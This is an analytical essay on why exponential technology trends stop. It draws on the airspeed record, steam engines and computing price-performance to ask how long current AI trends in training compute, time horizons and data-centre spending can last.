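When a device reaches its limit, growth in the function continues only if someone has a successor ready. Devendra Sahal, whose 1981 book supplied several of AI Impacts' series, used the term "technological guidepost" to describe this pattern. TheoryHub's *technological guidepost* defines it as a basic design that sets the direction of later innovation. In AI Impacts' summary, engineers keep the design's essential features and make many small improvements. Progress stops once they have the best possible version and restarts when a new guidepost appears.

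Sometimes a new method takes over from older ones without a wait. In refrigeration, the older methods reached 0.7 degrees above absolute zero in 1932. Magnetic cooling reached 0.29 degrees the next year and 0.0044 degrees by 1937, about 160 times colder than the old record.

Engines came to farms much later. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, and two centuries later farmers were still ploughing with horses. By 1902 the best steam engines were about 40 times as efficient as Newcomen's, but Roots of Progress (2024) explains that steam engines never became light enough for most farms, where heavy machines damage the soil. Powered tractors became widespread only when the internal combustion engine offered more power for its weight.

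The lack of a successor technology may also explain the long pauses in the records for superconducting temperature and light intensity. AI Impacts does not identify a cause for either pause, so this is only a possibility. The missing technology can also be a different kind of device, such as the breathing equipment that balloonists needed before they could go much higher.

### Demand, regulation and research that moves elsewhere

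Growth can also stop because further improvement is no longer worth the cost. On a 3,500-mile flight, doubling the speed from 550 to 1,100 mph saves 3.2 hours. The next doubling saves 1.6 hours and the one after that 0.8, while the time spent getting to the airport stays the same. Constant percentage growth in speed therefore saves travellers less and less time, which supports Lienhard's doubt that much motive remained to fly faster. Concorde, the supersonic airliner, carried its last passengers in 2003 and had no successor.

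Regulation also contributed. According to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 to protect the public from sonic booms. The ban meant that airliners could not cross the country at supersonic speed. Concorde's history is therefore poor evidence of how much passengers would have paid for speed without the ban.

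Growth that was stopped by a legal limit can resume if the law changes, whereas a thermodynamic limit is permanent. In July 2026 the FAA proposed to lift its ban on supersonic flight over land for aircraft whose sonic boom stays below 0.11 pounds per square foot at the ground. The change is already late, since a presidential order of June 2025 told the agency to repeal the ban by that December (National Law Review, *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*, 2026). Manufacturers also still need new noise standards for take-off and landing, and the proposal may never become a rule. If it does, passenger speeds could start rising again after half a century, mainly because of the change in law rather than better engines.

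Growth can also pause because researchers move on to something else. AI Impacts points out that several of the plateaus it identified overlap with the Second World War, which changed research priorities. The war could explain why some of these pauses began, but not why all of them lasted as long as they did. For example, the pause in the land speed record began in 1939 and outlasted the war by 18 years.

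Bloom and colleagues mention a more recent shift in chip design, from speed towards saving energy. A chart of speed alone would show growth slowing, but only because engineers had started working on a different measure. AI Impacts suggests, but doesn't test, that a fall in fuel prices could likewise slow growth in tractors' fuel efficiency, because farmers would have less reason to pay for it.

### The airspeed record

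Several of these causes affected the official airspeed record, which covers aircraft that carry people and take off under their own power.

| Year | Aircraft | Engine | Speed (mph) | Average growth per year since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Santos-Dumont 14-bis | Piston | 26 | – |
| 1913 | Deperdussin Monocoque | Piston | 127 | 26% |
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Piston | 469 | 5% |
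| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Jet | 606 | 4% |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | Jet | 1,132 | 6% |
| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | Jet, partly ramjet | 2,070 | 7% |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | Jet, partly ramjet | 2,193 | 0.5% |

After a very fast start, the air speed record rose by 5 or 6% a year from 1913 to 1965, doubling about every 13 years. It kept rising because jets took over just as piston engines neared their limit. The official record for a piston-engined plane in level flight, set in 2017, is only 13% higher than the speed the Messerschmitt reached in 1939.

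In this case, progress continued during the war but was kept secret. Nobody set an official speed record between April 1939 and November 1945, but a German rocket plane flew at 624 mph in 1941, faster than the Meteor that took the official record four years later.

*Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, by AI Impacts, identifies the Fairey Delta 2's 1956 flight as the main jump in the record, putting it 19 years ahead of its earlier trend. The record rose by an average of 16 mph a year before that flight and by 129 mph a year from then until 1965. But AI Impacts fitted straight lines, and a measure that grows by a constant percentage gains more miles per hour each year as it gets larger. In percentage terms, growth after 1956 looks much like growth in the decades before.

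Growth in top aircraft speed almost stopped after 1965 and stopped completely after 28 July 1976. On that day, two officers flew an SR-71 at 2,193 mph, according to Angela Woolen's account for the US Air Force. Astral Codex Ten says the trend ended because ramjets, the last type of engine in the sequence, reached their limit at about 3,500 km/h (roughly 2,200 mph), and then nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop anything better.

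The second step is more convincing than the first. The SR-71 could probably have gone faster. Altman, Newdick and Rogoway (2026) report in *Could NASA's SR-71 Blackbird Be Modified To Reach Mach 4?* that its airframe can exceed the aircraft's known top speed. NASA engineer Tim Conners calculated in the 1990s that a modified SR-71 could reach about 4,280 km/h, according to Correio do Estado's *Enquanto avião comercial voa a 800 km/h*, but no one has tested this in flight. Even if he was right, the 21% gain would have equaled less than four years of growth at the old rate, so speeds could have kept growing for longer only with a new kind of aircraft.

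Such aircraft were physically possible. In 1967 the X-15, a piloted rocket plane launched from a bomber, flew at about 4,500 mph, and in 2004 an uncrewed NASA craft with an air-breathing engine reached about 6,800 mph. But no government or company paid for a crewed plane that could take off by itself and fly that fast. Regulation probably mattered less for this record than for airliners, because the American ban applies only to civil flight and the record-breakers of the jet age were military and research aircraft.

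### Which endings forecasters can see coming

Forecasters can often see a physical ceiling in advance if scientists have already worked out the physics, but most of the improvement in steam engines came before they had. Engineers in James Watt's time measured an engine by its "duty", the amount of work it did per bushel of coal. Duty rose from about 5.6 million foot-pounds for Newcomen's engines to 128 million for one engine of 1842. On Lienhard's assumptions about coal, a perfect engine would reach roughly 880 million, but nobody could have calculated this until physicists measured how much work a given amount of heat can do. They did so in the 1840s, when the growth period was nearly over.

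How long growth can last also depends on how it is measured. Efficiency cannot exceed 100%, so steam engines had at most 1.9 doublings left after 1902. Lienhard's measure of coldness, based on the inverse of absolute temperature, has no ceiling because it keeps growing as the temperature approaches absolute zero. Airspeed falls between these two cases. If the record had kept doubling every 13 years after 1965, it would have reached the speed of a satellite in low orbit, about 17,500 mph, around 2005, and a craft at that speed no longer needs wings to stay up.

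Forecasters can only sometimes see limits on inputs in advance. They can compare the growth of an industry's spending with the growth of the economy, as Moore did with chip revenue, or compare the number of researchers it needs with the number available. From this they can estimate when growth in spending or hiring will have to slow. The technology can keep growing rapidly after that if people find ways to make better use of each dollar or researcher.

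Demand can be predictable too. Astral Codex Ten argues that a good economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next step in airspeed. That prediction is easier to make in hindsight than it was in 1965, when the record had risen by 83% in nine years. But Lienhard expressed doubts about faster flight in 1979, and the record has not been broken since.

Slowdowns caused by the lack of a successor technology are the hardest to foresee, because predicting when a successor will arrive means predicting an invention. Magnetic cooling arrived in 1933, but a year earlier even an engineer who knew everything about the older methods of refrigeration would have had good reason to expect a slowdown.

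A serious objection to relying on ceilings at all is that people have often declared them too early. Moore did so twice with the width of lines on chips. Astral Codex Ten adds that the United Nations has kept predicting that falling birth rates were about to level off, and that a series of official forecasts expected solar installations to stop accelerating. Its examples show that experts can make the same mistake year after year, but they can't show how often such forecasts fail, because it picked them for being embarrassing.

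According to Astral Codex Ten, the forecasters in those two cases expected the trend to level off because it seemed to have gone far enough, which makes their limit a guess. A calculated limit is a number that other people can check, derived from measured quantities and either a physical law or a count of something scarce. The calculation also shows what would have to change for the limit to move. An engineer could get past the 31% cap on a steam engine by using a colder condenser or hotter steam, which better metals would allow, so a forecaster should treat that cap as a limit on one kind of engine. The 100% limit applies to every engine, because exceeding it would violate the law of conservation of energy.

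Even a sound calculation gives only the latest date by which growth must end, and growth can end much earlier. The trend in steam engine efficiency would have reached the 100% limit in 1910, but actual efficiency fell behind the trend about 60 years before that.

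## Whether computing has had one long period of growth or several short ones

Rapid growth in computing has lasted about three decades or about eight, depending on the measure. Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, rose from the first microprocessor in 1971 until the mid-2000s and then stalled. The amount of computing a dollar buys has grown quickly since the mid-1940s and is still growing, though more slowly than before. Both measures describe the same machines, so computing is a good test of what should count as one growth period.

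### Kurzweil's case for a single long period

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. They span five types: electromechanical calculators like those of the 1890 US census, relay machines, vacuum-tube computers, computers with separate transistors, and computers with integrated circuits. Kurzweil accepted that each type follows an S-curve and levels off. In a talk printed in *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he explained that engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could make them no smaller, and then transistors replaced them. The computing power a dollar buys kept rising across all five types.

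He therefore wasn't worried about the coming end of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He expected it to end by 2019, when transistor features would be only a few atoms wide, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth device type.

Kurzweil's curve rises faster than an exponential. Price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. He attributed this acceleration to feedback between computing power and designers' knowledge, W. In his model, computing power is proportional to W, and W grows at a rate proportional to the computing power in use, so both grow exponentially. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, at a rate g, then dW/dt ∝ e^(gt) · W, and the growth rate of knowledge also rises over time.

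In this model, more resources always mean faster growth. But Bloom and colleagues found that the chip industry needed 18 times as much research effort to keep transistor counts growing at a steady rate.

### A slow century before 1944

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) dates the start of rapid growth much later than Kurzweil did. Nordhaus, an economist, collected data on the speed and cost of 253 devices and measured their speed relative to a person calculating by hand. The price of a unit of computing fell about seven-trillion-fold between 1850 and 2006. Nearly all of that fall came after a break in the trend, which he estimated statistically at 1944, give or take a few years. Before the 1940s, computing improved by around 3% a year, probably not much faster than productivity in the economy as a whole. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, an abacus champion took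 an average of 75 seconds to add up 50 numbers, while the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in Japan took 120.

Kurzweil's three-year doubling time for 1910 to 1950 is therefore probably an average of three slow decades and a burst in the 1940s. If price-performance had doubled every three years from 1910 to 1940, it would have improved about 1,000-fold. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2001), an earlier draft of Nordhaus's study, put the gain for the whole century before the war at perhaps tenfold. Its early figures are rough, and some estimates for the same machine differ by a factor of three, but errors of that size could not hide a 1,000-fold improvement.

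The later start also weakens the historical support for Kurzweil's argument. He counts four successions, but two of them came before rapid growth or just as it began. Only the transistor and the integrated circuit clearly sustained rapid growth when an older device was nearing its limits.

### Dennard scaling and clock speed

Until the mid-2000s, engineers who made transistors smaller could also run them faster because of Dennard scaling, a relationship that Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM described in 1974. A transistor that switches f times a second uses power of roughly C · V² · f, where V is the voltage and C is the capacitance, or the charge the transistor stores per volt.

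Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of its old size and lower the voltage by the same factor. The capacitance falls to 0.7 of its old value, and the square of the voltage falls to half. The clock can run 1.4 times as fast because smaller transistors switch sooner. Each transistor then uses half as much power and takes up half the area, so designers got twice as many transistors and a faster clock with the same heat from each square millimetre of chip.

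Dennard scaling failed because engineers could not keep lowering the voltage. At very low voltages a transistor never switches off completely, so current leaks through it and produces heat even when it is idle. If the voltage stays the same and the clock still speeds up by a factor of 1.4, each transistor uses as much power as its larger predecessor did. The heat per square millimetre then doubles with every generation, reaching 16 times its original level after four. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) dates the end of Dennard scaling to around 2004. Clock speeds levelled off at roughly 3.5 billion steps a second.

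The growth period for microprocessor clock speed therefore lasted about 33 years, but this length also depends on which devices are counted. Including the early electronic computers gives about sixty years of growth and 16 doublings. In Nordhaus' data, the median clock speed was about 25,000 steps a second for machines of the 1940s, 5.6 million for those of the 1970s and 1.8 billion for those of 2000–06. Growth was uneven, and the median rose by less than 50% between the 1970s and the 1980s.

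Dennard scaling also explains much of the fall in energy per computation. According to Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023), this energy halved about every 1.5 years for some 60 years, in a series that runs to 2009. The energy for one switch is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared (C · V²), so under ideal Dennard scaling it falls to about 0.35 of its previous value with each generation. If a generation takes two years, the energy halves every 1.3 years, close to the measured rate. If the voltage stays fixed, only the capacitance falls, and the energy takes about four years to halve. Real chips have other ways to save energy, so the four-year figure is an estimate of the effect of shrinking alone.

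### More transistors with less shrinking

After clock speeds stalled, the number of transistors on a chip kept growing. Our World in Data found that it had doubled about every two years for more than half a century and was still doing so in 2023.

The physicist Richard Jones, in *Moore's Law, past and future*, looked instead at how tightly engineers can pack transistors. He estimated the smallest area a transistor can occupy by multiplying the spacing between neighbouring wires by the spacing between neighbouring gates, the electrodes that switch transistors on and off. By this measure, density doubled every 2.2 years from 1994 until 2002 and slightly more slowly until 2009. A new design, in which the transistor's channel stands upright like a fin, then extended the trend for about another decade. The pace has clearly levelled off with the latest generation from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.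 TSMC sells this generation as "2 nm", but Jones explains that such names are marketing and no longer describe any dimension of the circuit.

The two accounts are compatible because a larger chip can hold more transistors even if the transistors barely shrink. Manufacturers also mount several chips in one package. Moore's law in its original form, about the number of components on a chip, could therefore outlast the shrinking that used to drive it.

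Larger chips now reduce the cost of each transistor less than they used to. Kressel, in *The end of Moore's Law?*, reports that a single transistor sold for a dollar in 1960, while a chip with a billion of them now costs less than three dollars. That means the price per transistor halved about 28 times, or roughly once every two years. Moore's industry-wide average had already fallen to one five-millionth of a dollar by 2003, which accounts for 22 of those halvings and leaves only about six for the next two decades. The comparison is crude because it sets an industry average against the price of one chip, but it suggests that the fall in cost had slowed. Kressel adds that the cost of making each transistor has started to rise for the most advanced chips, which are now worth using only in products with large sales or very high performance.

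### The price of computing since 2000

Buyers care more about the price of computation than about transistors, and Coyle and Hampton's data on that price run to 2022. They matched the prices of general-purpose processors (CPUs) to their scores on standard tests. They also examined graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed for images and now used in AI because they do many simple calculations at once. The table shows their growth rates and Nordhaus's as the number of years the inflation-adjusted price of a unit of computing took to halve.

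| Period | What the price is for | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1940s to 1950s | Whole computers | 1.8 |
| 1950s to 1960s | Whole computers | 1.6 |
| 1960s to 1970s | Whole computers | 2.2 |
| 1970s to 1980s | Whole computers | 2.4 |
| 1980s to 1990s | Whole computers | 0.9 |
| 1990s to 2000–06 | Whole computers | 1.1 |
| 2000–05 | CPUs | 1.5 |
| 2005–15 | CPUs | 3.4 |
| 2015–22 | CPUs | 21 |
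| 2006–15 | GPUs | 2.1 |
| 2015–22 | GPUs | 3.7 |

The figures for computers and for chips are not strictly comparable, because the price of a computer can move differently from the price of its processor. The slowdown within each chip series is clearer. The yearly fall in price slowed from 36% to 19% and then to 3% for CPUs, and from 28% to 17% for GPUs.

The 21-year figure for CPUs probably overstates the recent slowdown. It averages four tests. On one of them, which times a single task with decimal numbers, computing became about 15% more expensive each year after 2015. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy users may have pushed up the price of chips that do well on this test. Pandemic shortages may also have contributed, although the slowdown began earlier. On the two tests of how much work a chip does when handling many tasks at once, the price of computing still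 halved every six or seven years.

How fast the overall price of computing has fallen since 2015 depends on how much computing people do on GPUs. Nobody has good data on this, so Coyle and Hampton tried three assumptions. The combined price halved about every 16 years if GPUs made up only 5% of use by 2022, and every 3.6 years if they made up half. An index weighted by the chips in the world's 500 fastest supercomputers halved about every five years. The slowest estimate implies that the long growth period had more or less ended by 2022, while the fastest implies that it was continuing at about half its old speed.

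None of them fits Kurzweil's expectation that growth would keep speeding up. The formula he fitted to his 49 machines implies that a dollar should have bought about 155 times as much computing in 2022 as in 2015. In Coyle and Hampton's data, a dollar bought 3.7 times as much on GPUs and about 1.25 times as much on CPUs. Their GPU figures are for 32-bit arithmetic, and AI developers have gained more by using numbers with fewer bits. But those gains would have had to add more than five doublings in seven years to match Kurzweil's formula.

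### How long each series has lasted

| Measure | Rapid growth began | Typical doubling or halving time | Latest state | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed of microprocessors | 1971 | 2.7 years | Stalled around 2004 | About 33 years |
| Transistors per chip | 1960s | 2 years | Still doubling in 2023 | Over 50 years |
| Cost per transistor | 1960 | 2 years | Rising for the most advanced chips | About 60 years |
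| Energy per computation | 1940s | 1.5 years | Series ends in 2009 | At least 60 years |
| Price of computing, CPUs only from 2000 | About 1944 | 1.5 years | Nearly flat in 2015–22 | About 70 years |
| Price of computing, including GPUs | About 1944 | 1.5 years | Halving every 3.7 years on GPUs | Nearly 80 years by 2022 |

The longest figure fits the definition of a growth period only loosely, because the definition requires a roughly constant rate. In the table of prices, the halving time varies from 0.9 to 3.7 years even excluding the later CPUs. Nordhaus found two statistically significant accelerations, in 1945 and 1985, so a strict reader could divide the record into a period of about forty years, a faster one of about twenty, and a slower one since.

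That division matters for predicting how much cheaper computing will be in ten years. Someone predicting only that it will be cheaper can treat the whole record as one period. A 30-fold drop would require the price to halve every two years, but at recent rates the price of computing on GPUs would fall by a factor of about six or seven over the decade.

### Growth in chips, systems and sales

Few other technologies have doubled their performance as many times as computing has, partly because a chip consists of a huge number of nearly identical parts. An engineer who shrinks each part by 30% in both length and width can fit twice as many into the same area, and the extra parts let the chip do more calculation. Car makers have no comparable way to double the distance a car travels on a litre of fuel.

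Faster chips are of little use unless the rest of the computer improves too, including its memory, cooling and internal connections. Manufacturers also need growing sales to pay for each new factory. The cost of a factory doubled about every four years for decades, and Kressel puts it at more than $10 billion. Manufacturers could afford this only because each generation of chips found new uses and more buyers.

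Growth on all three levels helps to explain why computing kept improving after Dennard scaling ended. When clock speeds stalled, designers put several processors on each chip, and programmers found work for them to do in parallel. In Coyle and Hampton's tests, the time a chip needed for a single task fell more slowly after 2005, but the number of tasks it could finish in a given time grew at almost its old rate until about 2015. Depending on all three levels also creates more ways for growth to end, since a shortage of buyers or of suitable programs could stop it while chips still had room to improve.

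Parallel processors help only when a job divides into parts. If a fraction p of a program has to run step by step, n processors speed it up by a factor of 1 ÷ (p + (1 − p)/n), a result known as Amdahl's law. When p is 10%, 16 processors run the program 6.4 times as fast, a thousand run it 9.9 times as fast, and no number of processors can make it ten times as fast. Extra processors help more when users have more data to process, because each processor can work on its own share. With the same 10%, a thousand processors get through about 900 times as much work in the same time. AI relies on multiplying very large tables of numbers, work that divides well, so it has gained far more from parallel machines than most older software did.

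Parallel machines still have the heat problem. Even if designers hold voltage and clock speed constant, each generation of smaller transistors gives off about 1.4 times as much heat per square millimetre. Eventually a chip has more transistors than it can safely run at once.

### What specialised chips add

Nvidia's H100, a chip that powered much of the AI boom, got only a fraction of its improvement over earlier chips from smaller transistors. Jones attributes much of the rest to better ways of representing numbers and doing the arithmetic that AI needs. Connecting processors and memory in one package also helped.

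These gains are real, but some have an obvious limit. Replacing 32-bit numbers with 16-bit ones lets a chip move twice as many through the same wires and shrinks the multiplying circuits by more than half. Designers can then go to 8, 4, 2 and finally 1 bit, so at most five halvings are possible, and the numbers may become too imprecise for the task long before the last one. Better packaging and task-specific circuits have no limit that is as easy to calculate, but Jones suspects that they will also bring diminishing returns.

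Companies can also get more computing by buying more chips. This doesn't make each calculation cheaper, so spending on chips and electricity rises roughly in proportion to the amount of computing.

### Whether another successor is bound to arrive

Modis, who argues that exponentials turn into S-curves, accepts that one S-curve can follow another. But in *there will be no singularity extended* (2011), a comment on his own argument, he objects that growth slows between them. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he adds that a chain of small S-curves usually lies inside a larger one, which also levels off. His examples are the discovery of the stable chemical elements, in four phases over three centuries, and the building of Italy's railways, in three waves.

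Modis also forecast that the number of transistors on a microprocessor would rise less than eightfold from its level around 2012 and level off by the late 2020s. He then expected about twenty years of slow growth in microchips, with new S-curves starting from around 2030. Our World in Data found that counts kept doubling every two years until 2023, which would mean a rise of about 45-fold in the first eleven years, so Modis, like Moore before him, put the ceiling too low.

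His point about slow periods has held up better, at least for CPUs, whose price-performance has barely improved since 2015. But GPUs were already spreading when CPUs slowed down, and they kept the price of computing falling for tasks that suited them. Modis' larger S-curve is little help in forecasting when computing as a whole will slow down, because nobody can tell how large that curve is until growth has slowed.

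The history of computing gives some reason to expect more successors, but two clear cases are a small sample. Aircraft engineers in 1965 could have pointed to a similar record, but no new type of engine extended it. Jones also warns that CMOS, the kind of circuit used in nearly all chips, has been so successful that it has crowded out the alternatives. Some of them might have advantages, but they have had much less time and money to develop.

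Kurzweil's proposed successor to shrinking transistors, three-dimensional circuits, has partly arrived. Jones reports that the industry's 2023 roadmap includes stacking circuits in several layers once transistors stop shrinking, so Kurzweil was right about the direction and roughly right about when shrinking would run into trouble. But Kressel reports that the industry expects three-dimensional designs to take ten years to double transistor density, compared with two under Moore's law. A successor technology can therefore arrive roughly on time without keeping growth at its old rate.

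### How much room is left

The roadmap implies that there is very little room left for shrinking. It includes one more design, due in 2031, which stacks the two kinds of transistor in a CMOS circuit and roughly doubles density. It projects no further reduction in size after that. At the old pace, one doubling would have taken 2.2 years. However, this is an industry plan, and engineers have revised such plans before.

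Energy per operation has a firmer limit. Landauer's principle holds that erasing one bit of information takes at least k · T · ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. According to Jones, CMOS circuits use several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more energy per operation than this minimum. The table shows the headroom in halvings for three readings of "several", calculated as log₂(present energy use / limit). The last two columns assume that energy use halves every 1.5 years, as it has historically, or every four years, as it could if transistors shrank without lower voltages.

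| Present energy use, as a multiple of the limit | Halvings left | Years left at 1.5 years per halving | Years left at 4 years per halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 15 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 20 | 53 |
| 100,000 | 16.6 | 25 | 66 |

If two estimates of the distance to the limit differ by a factor of 100, the estimated times to reach it differ by 10 years at the fast rate and 26 years at the slow one. Using the slow rate instead of the fast one adds 25 to 41 years. All of these estimated times are upper bounds for CMOS, which will probably stop improving well before the limit because its transistors need enough voltage to keep random thermal motion from flipping them. Engineers would need a different kind of circuit to get the remaining improvement. A circuit that avoided erasing information could, in principle, use less energy than Landauer's minimum.

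## How old the current AI trends are and what they depend on

The price of computing has fallen quickly for about eighty years, but the AI trends that depend on it are much younger. Forecasters extrapolate mainly from five of these trends: training compute, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the time horizon, investment by data-centre builders, and algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, reports the first two on its *Trends in AI* dashboard. The ECI combines models' results on many tests into one score. METR measures the time horizon. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026) gives the investment plans of four of the largest builders of data centres. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives estimates of algorithmic efficiency, which rises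 when developers need less training compute to reach the same level of ability.

| Trend | Start | Age in late 2026 | Latest rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest language models | 2020 | 6 years | 5-fold a year (doubles every 5 months) | Epoch AI |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | 2023 | 3 years | 77% a year (doubles every 15 months) | Tom's Hardware |
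| Algorithmic efficiency of language models | 2019 | 7 years | About 3-fold a year (doubles every 8 months) | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Time horizon at 50% success | 2019 | 7 years | Doubles every 3 months since 2024 | METR |
| ECI of the best model | 2024 | 2 years | 14 points a year | Epoch AI |

The start dates depend partly on which data people have collected. The table dates the spending boom from 2023 because it followed the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Training compute has a longer history. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train notable AI models in general has multiplied by four to five each year since 2010. At 16 years, even that trend is shorter than the shortest of the fourteen records in Lienhard's table, which covers 17 years. But it amounts to 32 to 37 doublings, about as many as the 33 for computers, the highest number in his table. The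 comparison slightly favors AI because Lienhard mostly measured performance, while a company can raise training compute simply by spending more.

### The change of pace around 2024

Several of these trends changed speed around 2024. In METR's data, the time horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. Epoch AI found a similar change in the ECI. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Models without reasoning gained 6 points a year. If a growth period must have a roughly constant rate, the current periods for both measures are only two or three years old.

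Growth in the supply of AI chips slowed while AI abilities sped up. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Abilities may have sped up later partly because developers needed time to install the chips they bought in 2023 and train models on them. Even so, a forecaster can't assume that growth in abilities and growth in chip supply will speed up or slow down together over a year or two.

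The 89-day figure is less reliable than the 196-day one. It is based on fewer models, and METR got 109 days for the same period with its previous set of tasks. METR also timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

Even these tasks are no longer enough to measure the newest models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task set. METR added the warning in May 2026, when it posted a result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Its data therefore can't show whether the 89-day pace has continued, even setting aside disputes about the shape of the curve.

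Epoch AI can still score new models on the ECI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the lead with 166 points in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and in November Epoch AI still put the trend at 14 points a year. A point on this index has no obvious meaning, so a steady gain in points is not by itself exponential growth. But Cunningham and colleagues estimate that multiplying training compute by e (2.72) adds about 6.5 points, so each doubling adds about 4.5. A gain of 14 points a year is therefore equivalent to about three doublings of training compute.

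### Inputs and results

Spending and training compute are inputs, because developers choose how much to buy, while the time horizon and the ECI are results. Epoch AI reports that the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year and that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips rises by 49% a year. Together, these imply that training compute grows 5.2-fold a year (3.5 × 1.49), close to the measured fivefold growth. Counted in doublings, about three-quarters of that growth comes from bigger budgets and a quarter from better chips.

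Algorithmic efficiency comes from research and helps produce better models. It is hard to measure because researchers usually calculate it as the improvement that growth in compute can't explain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of threefold annual gains for the initial stage of training, and of 3.5-fold and tenfold for the whole process. Better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

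Growth in algorithmic efficiency may also depend on the growth of compute. One study found efficiency gains of only 1.5-fold a year for small models, against 2.5-fold for the largest. A method that helps only very large models is of little use to a developer who can't afford to train one. If spending on compute slowed, some of the growth in algorithmic efficiency might slow too.

A trend can continue after one of its inputs stops growing. Developers used to improve models mainly by pre-training larger ones, teaching them to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. Then they turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to correct answers. They also let models reason for longer before answering. The airspeed record kept rising in a similar way when jets succeeded piston engines. In AI, general ability is the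 function, and each training method is a device that serves it.

### Ord's case for a slowdown from 2027

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks that reinforcement learning will soon have little room left to scale. In *How well does RL scale?* (Ord, 2025), he argues that it is a surprisingly inefficient way to turn extra compute into ability. Most of the improvement comes from models using longer chains of reasoning well, and users pay for the extra reasoning with every question. He also thinks growth in pre-training compute has stalled, so he expects less progress from compute than many people had assumed.

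His argument about cost starts from his estimate that, by October 2025, developers had scaled up reinforcement learning about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training. They could do this because they had started from almost nothing. If a developer spends $100 million on pre-training and $100 on reinforcement learning, a million-fold increase in reinforcement learning brings spending on it to $100 million and the total to $200 million. Another tenfold increase brings it to $1 billion and the total to $1.1 billion, which is 5.5 times as much.

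In a later online discussion, he said that his prediction was more about an appreciable slowdown from 2027 than about 2026, when a lot of new computing capacity was due to arrive. The ECI's steady rise through 2026 is therefore not evidence against his prediction. He added that METR's time horizons might keep rising even during a slowdown, because developers can pay for more reasoning and the measure may not account for the cost.

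The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it applies to only one method of training. Overall progress will slow only if developers also fail to find another method that is still cheap to expand. Longer reasoning also has more room to grow than its cost in 2025 suggested. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing capacity behind it grew only 2.6-fold. Ord gives a good reason to doubt that the pace since 2024 will last, but he would be right even if progress only returned to the slower pace of earlier years.

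### How long spending can grow at 77% a year

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $410 billion on capital projects in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, a rise of 77%. Most of this money goes to AI. Later figures in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) confirm the plan, with third-quarter spending of more than $210 billion, up 84% on a year earlier, and combined forecasts of $720–740 billion for the year.

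Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes total AI investment of nearly $1 trillion a year as almost 1% of world output, so world output is somewhat above $100 trillion. Assume that it is $110 trillion and grows by 5% a year in dollars. The four companies' $725 billion is then 0.66% of world output. If their spending grows at a rate g, the number of years until it reaches a share s of world output is

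t = ln(s ÷ 0.0066) ÷ ln((1 + g) ÷ 1.05)

| Growth in spending per year | Years from 2026 until 5% of world output | Years from 2026 until all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 77% | 3.9 | 9.6 |
| 70% | 4.2 | 10.4 |
| 40% | 7.0 | 17.5 |
| 20% | 15.2 | 37.6 |

If the four companies' spending kept growing 77% a year, it would reach 5% of world output by about 2030 and all of it by about 2036, so the present rate can't last a decade. Changing the assumptions about world output makes little difference. Starting with world output of $100 trillion or $120 trillion moves the later date by about two months, and assuming no economic growth makes it ten months earlier. The economy would have to grow far faster than it ever has to delay the limit by much. Like Moore's comparison of chip revenue with gross world product, the calculation gives only a latest possible date, and investors would almost certainly stop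 paying long before then.

Together, these four companies and Oracle are already spending more on capital projects than their operations bring in. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that their combined capital spending was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter, and it did. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) calculates that the five spent $230.4 billion in their most recent quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in. Microsoft was the only one whose operations paid for all its capital spending. In a November survey by Bank of America, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the largest AI spenders to announce a cut within six months.

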